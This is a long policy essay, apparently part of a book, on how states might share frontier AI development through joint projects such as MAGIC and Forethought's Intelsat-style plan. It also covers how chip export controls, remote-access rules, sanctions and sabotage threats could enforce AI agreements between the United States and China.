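A state whose own engineers help run an AI project can learn that a training run has started without measuring power use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that partners would have to tell one another when a run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. Outside inspectors have to infer this from logs and sensors. Insiders can also judge things that compute records do not show, such as whether staff took the safety tests seriously.

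Joint work also eases the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspections can reveal too much. Partners have less to hide from each other if they developed the secrets together.

Tight security would undo some of the assurance that governments get from having their own scientists on a shared project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that scientists work in separate compartments on a network cut off from the internet, so that no single spy could steal everything. But scientists who see only their own compartment cannot assure their government about the rest. Each partner would need a few people with access to the whole project, and spy agencies would most want to recruit those people.

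### Secret projects outside

Partners in a joint project learn nothing about what the others are doing elsewhere. As a partial solution, Sastry and colleagues suggest that partners could raise their investments in steps, each matching the other. The more a state puts into the joint project, the less it has left for a secret one of similar size. CERN shows that growth in steps can work, since its members approved and paid for each new accelerator separately and could build confidence before committing more.

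The reassurance comes late, however. Suppose two rivals each own 200,000 H100s and move some of them into a joint cluster:

| Moved to the joint cluster | Left at home | Time for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 180,000 | 16 days |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 180,000 | 20,000 | Nearly 5 months |
| 195,000 | 5,000 | 19 months |

A state that has contributed half its chips can still do the forbidden run in a month. The last row is reassuring only if the state really has just 200,000 chips. If it has another 20,000 uncounted chips, the run takes less than four months instead of 19. A joint project that is meant to be the only one therefore still needs the chip registry and the searches for hidden sites.

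A joint project might need better inspections than a deal without one. In the earlier formula, which used invented numbers, a deal was worth 6 to each side, undetected cheating was worth 10 and detected cheating was worth 2, so inspectors needed a 50% chance of catching a cheater. If sharing the project's results raises the value of the deal to 9, they need only a 12.5% chance. But a cheater could also take the project's methods home. Suppose that raises the value of undetected cheating to 14 and detected cheating to 6, since nobody can take the methods back. Inspectors then need a 62.5% chance of catching a cheater, which is higher than with no joint project. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this danger. They want their project to find safer designs that need smaller models, but warn that anyone who applied the same techniques to the largest models could make those models much more capable.

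States that give a shared project a monopoly also have to settle whose developers stop their own AI training first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. An AI monopoly could easily run into the same dispute. China would want American companies to stop their own training at the start, and the United States would want to search for hidden Chinese clusters before those companies stopped.

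### Four designs

Sastry and colleagues set out options for a joint project. Hausenloy and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, a consortium called MAGIC that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training above a compute threshold. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that a global cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

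Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the F-35 programme. The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. The paper includes a draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

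| | Sastry and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Could include rivals | Any state; the US and China might lead | The US, its allies and companies; not China | Nine founders led by the US; others, including China, may join later |
| Voting | Not specified | Not specified | The US decides after consulting the others | The US has 52%; major decisions need two-thirds |
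| Weights | Held centrally or by licensed bodies | In an isolated facility | Held centrally or by licensed bodies | Encrypted and split among the founders |
| Location of compute | Not specified | Neutral ground, such as Singapore | The US | Half in the US, half in other founding states |
| Exclusivity | Optional | Ban on other training above 10^24 FLOP | Newest chips go to the project first, perhaps later to it alone | Other training above 10^27 FLOP needs approval |

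The two thresholds show how hard it is to make a project exclusive. A thousand H100s can reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a cluster that small uses about 1 MW, which satellites cannot reliably identify. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that cloud companies block large runs and that member states check one another. They leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible, and accept that the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

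Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher and much easier to check, but it would leave a lot of powerful AI outside the project. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of that limit. However, the draft treaty allows the project to change the limit.

As an alternative to an outright ban, Belfield proposes that the project buy each new generation of chips, use them for the largest training runs, and pass them on to licensed companies when the next generation arrives. This would be easier for inspectors to check than a ban, since few factories make the chips. But the 20 million chips already in use would remain outside the project.

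### Who gets to decide

Intelsat's history suggests that smaller partners can influence decisions even when one partner is dominant. Under the first agreement, signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

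The terms were also temporary. The allies accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Using temporary terms helped the negotiators finish in only two years, and Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months later.

Under Forethought's plan, the United States could make everyday decisions alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need another 14.7% of the votes, nearly as much as the other eight founders hold together (15%).

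This check may be weaker than it looks. The plan sets aside 23% of the shares for later buyers, and any that companies buy carry no votes. Until other states buy some of them, the voting shares add up to 77% at most. If the parties counted only those, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds. Under the plan it would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty includes only the two-thirds requirement. Forethought expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong, and this one is easy to fix.

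### Who holds the weights

A partner with many votes could still lose control of the project if someone else took the model. The simplest protection is to keep the weights in one place and let members send questions to the model over a network. Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, also considers giving copies to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Belfield compares this to a central uranium enrichment plant that sends fuel to power stations, which inspectors then watch for diversion. The comparison makes licensing look safer than it is, because diverting fuel leaves a power station with less to show inspectors, while a licensee can copy a model and still show them the original.

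Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, splitting them among the nine founders, and requiring six founders to agree before anyone can unlock them. Five dishonest founders could not unlock the model by themselves, and any four could keep it locked. This works well for a model in storage, but chips need the weights in usable form to run it, so whoever controls the building that houses the chips has a chance to copy them. Confidential computing might prevent this, but nobody has shown that it can withstand attacks by a state.

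The location of the machines may therefore matter more than the voting rules. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, protected by its security agencies, and rejects spreading them over several countries as less efficient and harder to secure and monitor. Keeping them in the United States would probably protect the weights best from outsiders, but it would not protect the allies from the host. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches, in case the United States seizes the data centres once it has AGI. A government planning to do that would presumably disable the switches on its own soil first. Chips that stop unless they receive fresh permission would be harder to take over.

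### Less racing or a faster race

Supporters expect a joint project to reduce racing because its members would no longer compete with one another, and a large lead would give them time to be careful. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a critical point could be hugely valuable.

To get that lead, Forethought proposes that the project do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives. A state outside the project would see its rivals pooling their money and chips to pull further ahead, and states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China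 could end with the other side winning, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI.

Belfield replies that a joint project is less threatening than a purely American one. An American president could plan a surprise attack in secret, but could hardly persuade a group of allies and companies to join one without the plan leaking. This should calm fears of a sudden attack, but it does less to reassure a government that fears falling permanently behind, which could happen without any attack.

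Forethought therefore proposes compensating outsiders for accepting the arrangement. Countries that refrain from large training runs would get cheap access to models, promises to respect their sovereignty, and a combined 10% of the shares. Half of those shares would be divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. That could still be worth a great deal if AGI transforms the economy, and China could buy more shares if it joined. But it is hard to imagine Beijing giving up its own frontier models for such a small share.

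### Concentrated power

The more thoroughly a project prevents racing, the more power it has. Sastry and colleagues say that a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that at worst an oppressive government might end up with a monopoly. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

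Forethought sees this as a reason for several democracies to run the project together, since each would insist on checks for fear of losing out to the others. Belfield compares an allied project with a purely American one and with private companies on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. Belfield concedes that the number of leading Western projects might fall from about four to one, which would leave less room for different approaches.

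A national project could have checks of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress create an expert board with the legal power to approve or refuse each new training run, that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause, and that the project prepare for insiders trying to seize power. These measures are sensible for a joint project too, but in a national one they work only as long as the government obeys its own laws. A joint project also has foreign partners, who are harder for a government to dismiss than a board.

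### Leaks and slow decisions

Adding partners increases the number of people who could leak secrets, and suppliers are a particular risk. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco by treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium. A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. This happened while the three governments were still cooperating, and none of them had meant to share the designs.

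If each of nine partners in a shared project had a 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 37%. That risk should be compared with the risk if there were no shared project. If the alternative were four separate companies with a 15% chance each, the chance of at least one leak would be 48%. These percentages are made up, but company security was poor when Belfield wrote in 2024. No AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The top levels, meant to keep out hostile states, would probably require windowless offices, a ban on personal phones, and checks on employees' finances and relatives. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and put off recruits.

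Making decisions by committee would slow the project further. The F-35, which Belfield takes as a model, is notorious for delays and overspending. Intelsat could wait 60 days for its members to agree, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in that time. Delay does the most harm when members are deciding whether to stop something dangerous, so they could require a large majority to start a run or release a model, but let any one member pause the project briefly. Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which the project would pause whenever a participating country raised a serious concern.

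*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that private companies, rather than a joint government project, build AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world. It argues that this would be more practical than a copy of CERN or Intelsat, especially if there is little time left. That may be right, but a rival government that owned some shares could not stop a training run, and would still have to find out what the company was doing.

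### Whether the United States and China could share a project

Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, brought rivals together, but their work was mainly scientific. Frontier AI has much greater military value, and China could steal the models far more easily if it joined the project. Belfield proposes that the allied project instead reassure China by sharing edited risk assessments and perhaps admitting inspectors.

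The strongest argument against an allied project without China is that it does not restrain the rival most likely to race. If the greatest danger is that someone loses control of an advanced system, preventing careless development matters more than who owns the system. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Forethought keeps Taiwan off its list of founders, even though Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, partly so that China might join.

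Belfield is probably right about a full frontier project in the near future. Neither government would hand over its best methods, and each would suspect the other of holding something back. But the argument is much weaker against a smaller project. Sastry and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI systems. The two countries could use models whose weights are already public, so there would be no secret weights to steal. They would still have to decide which findings to share, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

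### When one partner leaves

Suppose two rival states build a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a small neutral country. Each pays half the cost and keeps another 50,000 chips at home. They begin a joint training run of 10^26 FLOP, and on day 20 one of them announces that it is leaving the project.

The half-finished model is the most urgent problem. With nine days of work left on the full cluster, a state that had the weights could finish at home in 18 days, while one starting over would need 58. The weights fit on a disk, so one dishonest technician could give either state that 40-day lead. If unlocking the stored copies requires both states' keys, neither state can use them alone, which is probably the fairest result. If the host country holds a third key and any two are enough, the host can give the model to whichever state it prefers or fears more.

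Notice periods make this worse. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and in three months the joint cluster could finish the current training run and two more. An agreement would have to stop all training as soon as either side gave notice, and seal the saved copies of the model before the staff left.

Dividing the chips fairly would give each state the 50,000 it paid for. Each would then have 100,000 at home and could do the whole run in 29 days instead of 58, which would leave both rivals better placed to race. They would do better to agree at the outset that the chips stay with the host, for permitted uses only. The host could enforce this crudely by cutting off the electricity, if it was willing to defy a much stronger state. If the chips needed signatures from both states to run, they would stop when either state withheld its signature, without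 the host having to act.

Nobody can divide or return the know-how. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that scientists sign secrecy agreements and promise not to work on similar projects afterwards, but a government that had just walked out would hardly enforce those promises against its own citizens. British scientists, for example, helped to build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and in 1946 the United States cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets. Britain had no American bombs or plans to work from, but it had scientists who remembered how the work was done, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

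AI know-how would be useful much sooner. If the joint team found methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of six, each state could train an equally capable model on its own 50,000 chips in about ten days. A partner would be most tempted to leave just after such a discovery, when it had learned the most and had the least to gain by staying.

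## Restricted access as a means of enforcement

Inspectors can show that a state or company has broken a promise, but someone else has to penalize the breach. For AI, the most discussed penalty is withholding chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing, which doesn't require the target's consent. Whether this supports an agreement depends on what the target has to do to regain access.

### Three reasons to withhold compute

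A government can restrict access for different purposes:

- Denial: it keeps a rival short of chips whatever the rival does, so that the rival stays behind.
- Sanction: it cuts off supply when the rival breaks a commitment, and restores it when the rival complies again.
- Inducement: it offers chips the rival could not otherwise get, for as long as the rival keeps a commitment.

The scores used earlier show how these differ. Mutual restraint was worth 6 to each state, undetected cheating 10 and detected cheating 2, so inspectors needed a 50% chance of catching a cheater. Now suppose that access to foreign chips is worth 2 points:

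| Policy | Undetected cheating | Restraint | Detected cheating | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| Denial | 8 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Sanction | 10 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| Inducement | 12 | 8 | 2 | 40% |

Under denial, the state loses 2 points whether it cheats or complies, so it has no more reason to keep its promise than before. Sanctions and inducements both make a promise easier to enforce, because the state has the chips while it seems to comply and loses them if inspectors catch it cheating. An inducement also makes signing more attractive, because it raises the value of restraint from 6 to 8.

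However, chips are an awkward reward because a state could also use them to cheat. If a state with 100,000 H100s receives another 100,000 for good behaviour, it can finish a forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days instead of 29.

Denial can also reduce the payoff from cheating, an effect the table leaves out. A state with only 5,000 H100s needs nineteen months for that run, so cheating may be worth less than 10 to it. Denial works even if the rival never promises anything, which is why it appeals to governments that expect no agreement. But a government can't punish a rival by cutting off chips that it already refuses to sell.

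### Why a penalty has to be reversible

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat needs a matching promise. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" must also convince people that he won't shoot if they stop. A permanent chip embargo includes no such promise. Once it begins, the target can't regain access to chips by complying, so it might as well go on cheating.

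American sanctions have often been hard to lift. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which withheld normal trade terms from communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until 2012, although presidents had certified Russia's compliance for nearly twenty years.

The opposite failure is to restore a penalty when there has been no breach. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. A year later, Iran exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium. China's leaders would presumably have this case in mind if the United States offered them chips in exchange for inspections.

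Reversibility also limits the damage from false alarms. An honest state could probably tolerate losing chip deliveries for a month while inspectors cleared up a mistake, but it would be reluctant to sign an agreement under which one mistake permanently ended its access.

Sanctions on chips work slowly because chips already delivered keep running. A party that broke its commitments would fall behind only once its rivals bought newer chips. A cloud company, by contrast, can close a customer's account in minutes. Sanctions therefore work much better on rented compute than on sold chips, but a cautious state will not want to depend on compute that can be cut off so quickly.

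### When sanctions have worked

The standard survey of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged 34% of 204 cases from the First World War onwards to be at least partly successful. Sanctions that sought a modest change of policy succeeded about half the time, and those meant to weaken a rival's military power about 31% of the time.

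These rates may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in most of the others, the target had given in to force, had never really conceded, or had other reasons to change. But surveys of imposed sanctions also miss threats that worked without being carried out, as Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). This matters for an AI agreement, which would rely mostly on threats.

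Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging. It argues that governments are most eager to sanction states they expect to clash with again, but that these states are the least willing to give way because a concession today would weaken them in the next dispute. Allies get into fewer such disputes and concede more. By this reasoning, Washington could use access to chips to influence Malaysia or the Netherlands more easily than to influence China.

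Restricting a rival's access to computing power would be most promising as a narrow penalty that is announced in advance, applies only if the rival breaks a rule it has already accepted, and ends when the rival complies. A demand that China give up frontier AI altogether would be much more like the cases that usually fail.

### American chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 BIS, the bureau that enforces American export controls, began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test, and both chips fell under the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes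 the 2023 rules as closing loopholes in the 2022 ones. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) traces this and other new rules into the second Trump administration.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy freely, most other countries were limited to about 50,000 H100s each up to 2027, and China remained shut out. Companies that met security conditions could bring more chips into the capped countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping AI from malicious actors while guaranteeing access to places willing to accept safety and security measures. The Trump administration announced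 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US government then moved towards allowing more chip sales to China. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license Nvidia's H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and that the government would take a 25% fee. The following month, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

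Under the conditions in the Federal Register, sales to China must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its users so that banned organisations can't get remote access. Demand turned out to be small. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that BIS granted licences in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

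### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get American compute by renting it abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in export controls to January 2009, when BIS decided that providing computing over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese developer barred from buying H100s could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

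The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the cloud service uncontrolled and instead requires licences for the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

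Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760

The newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so about 300 together reach the threshold. They would fill eight or nine of the 2,300 racks in the Meta cluster described at the start.

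At 40% of peak performance, 760 H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^25. The threshold is far below what a frontier training run needs today. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, in two years those 760 chips could train a model that matches a present-day 10^26 FLOP model in about three and a half months.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading 7,600 H100s over ten connected buildings. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, because that requires links that would bring the sites under the rule,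 but it could use them to answer customers' questions or run small experiments.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, and will review other applications case by case.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

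Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Providers that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

### How American policy fits the three uses

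The United States uses export controls on China mainly to deny it access to computing power. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions. A Chinese developer can't earn an exemption by capping its training runs or admitting inspectors, and the United States kept export controls out of its AI talks with Beijing.

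The H200 licences look more like an inducement, but their conditions are the wrong ones for enforcing an AI agreement. The buyer screens its users and the government collects a fee, while China promises nothing about how it will develop AI. A state could therefore buy the same number of H200s whether it kept or broke an AI agreement.

The United States has shown that it can suspend an export control in exchange for concessions. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own. Two months later it suspended the measure for a year, as part of a truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. The arrangement is temporary and reversible, and both sides gave something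 up, but it concerned trade, not AI commitments.

The policy towards other countries is much closer to sanctions and inducements. A Malaysian data centre loses access to future chips if it serves Chinese companies without a licence, and can keep buying if it complies. The AI Diffusion Rule offered countries a similar choice. American officials have recent experience of making access conditional, but for middlemen rather than for China, whose promises an agreement would need to enforce.

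The United States could turn the H200 policy into an inducement by licensing a fixed number of chips each year on condition that China let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres. The licences would lapse if the inspections stopped. Since China has shown little interest in the H200, the United States would probably have to offer something better.

### What gets through

A threat to withhold chips is weaker if the target can get them anyway. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. In practice the chips are divided among many buyers, and the range is wide because outsiders know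 little about how many were smuggled.

Much of the compute that reached Chinese companies came through legal gaps. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a server maker in California. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia. Computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips made up over $3 billion of that. The users included two of China's largest technology companies, ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres belongs to the Chinese company Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023 without listing Aivres. The November rule should make such arrangements harder, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

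Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported in November that the Justice Department was criminally investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything under American export controls, and BIS will normally refuse it.

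Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a significant risk of diversion but does not find that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months even though the Treasury secretary wanted it. BIS acted only after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. If those reports are right, a large supplier delayed a penalty against its own customer. The same could happen under an AI agreement, because every sanction on chips costs some company a sale.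 Automatic penalties would help, and so would giving the decision to a body that does not also promote exports.

### How much compute the controls keep from China

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, compares two directions for American policy by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the transactional scenario, the United States allows chip sales to China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium runs each scenario twice, because nobody knows how fast China can expand its own chip production.

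| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

We can convert a gap in compute very roughly into time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a party with g times less compute can match its rival's present training runs after ln g ÷ ln 6 years. A sevenfold gap equals about 13 months and a twelvefold gap about 17 months, so strict enforcement would add about four months in 2027. By 2030 it would add about eight months if Chinese production grows slowly, and about three and a half if it grows quickly. These figures are probably too high, because they leave out the new chips China would gain in the meantime and anything it copied from American models.

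The strict scenario also assumes that the government can close the back doors, which it has not yet done. Rhodium argues that even the transactional policy depends on closing them, since Chinese firms have less reason to use supervised American clouds if they can get unsupervised compute elsewhere. It thinks a muddled policy is more likely than either scenario in pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House push policy in different directions.

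### Whether controls buy time or use up leverage

The case for strict controls has become tied to the case for slowing AI development. Anthropic and others argue that AI may soon improve itself fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, the United States has little time to use its lead in compute. They add that it can risk developing AI more slowly only if China slows down too. With a 17-month lead, American developers could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be nearly a year ahead.

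This argument depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. Chip controls give the leader time but do not require it to use that time for safety, and a company that is ahead of China may still be racing its American competitors. A lead also protects only against a rival's AI, so it does little to reduce the danger from a careless American project.

Huang and others reply that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. In their view, every chip Nvidia can't sell in China becomes an order for Huawei, which spends the profits on better chips and factories. They would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because Washington could later use that dependence as leverage. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

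Rhodium's figures help show that the disagreement depends on whether strict controls speed up Chinese production. If they do, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth. The gap is five times in both cases, so strict controls would not have widened it by then. If Chinese production would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict controls leave a larger gap, whether that growth is fast or slow.

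The evidence slightly favours the second possibility. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and showed little enthusiasm for the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell, so it seems set on self-reliance whether or not Washington restricts sales. But controls make domestic chips more profitable and give Chinese engineers a larger home market to learn from, which probably helps them succeed somewhat sooner.

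Timing matters just as much, because the strict policy looks best in 2027 and may have lost much of its advantage by 2030. People who expect the decisive period for AI within a year or two have reason to focus mainly on 2027, while those who expect gradual change over decades have more reason to worry about what Chinese factories can make in the 2030s.

The Chinese government objects to all of the controls. Roll Call quotes its warning that measures before Congress would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". It has also retaliated, for example by restricting rare earth exports. For Beijing, relying on American chips that Washington can withdraw at will is a weakness to avoid. Chinese companies seem less concerned, since they have used billions of dollars' worth of servers in Southeast Asia. An offer of chips might therefore appeal more to Chinese developers than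 to the leaders who would have to accept its conditions.

Controls and negotiation can be compatible. A rival short of chips values access more, so years of denial could strengthen a later offer of access, provided it comes before the rival can supply itself. Congress may make such an offer harder by writing more of the policy into law, which leaves less for a president to promise to lift. Roll Call describes a bill under which the United States would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to adversaries, and would impose its own controls on the allies' companies if the allies refused.

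### Cutting off a company

Governments and cloud providers could also withhold compute from a developer that breaks its safety commitments. This would work quickly against OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute. Losing it would stop their research and their service to customers on the same day.

Amazon used restricted access as a means of enforcement on a small scale in January 2021, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler, which it accused of failing to remove violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks while it found other servers. A frontier developer would have much more trouble finding replacements, because few companies have 100,000 spare AI chips, and a government order could apply to all of those companies.

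Cloud providers are unlikely to cut off developers on their own initiative. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, so cutting off these developers would hurt the providers' own investments. If several providers agreed to refuse a customer without a legal order, they might also break antitrust law. And they cannot cut off a developer that owns its data centres, such as Google or Meta, so this penalty would most affect companies that rent.

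Cutting off all of a developer's computing power would also hurt innocent customers, such as hospitals and businesses. A regulator could instead order the provider to reduce the developer's training capacity without affecting the chips that serve customers. It could restore that capacity as soon as auditors confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. This would be easier to impose and reverse than closing the company down, and developers are more likely to take a penalty seriously if a regulator might actually use it.

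### The threat of sabotage

A chip embargo may take years to hurt a state, while a forbidden training run takes days or weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals will rely on a faster threat, sabotage. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, covertly at first and by open attack if necessary. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In the paper's view, MAIM already describes the situation of the great powers. It recommends making the situation more stable, for instance by agreeing how such a conflict would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

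If a threat like this lowers the earlier score for detected cheating from 2 to −10, inspectors need only a 20% chance of catching a cheater. But mistakes also do much more harm. If an honest state suffers an attack one time in ten, its average score falls from 6 to 4.4, and the chance of detection needed rises to 28%. The scores don't include the chance that an attack on a data centre starts a war.

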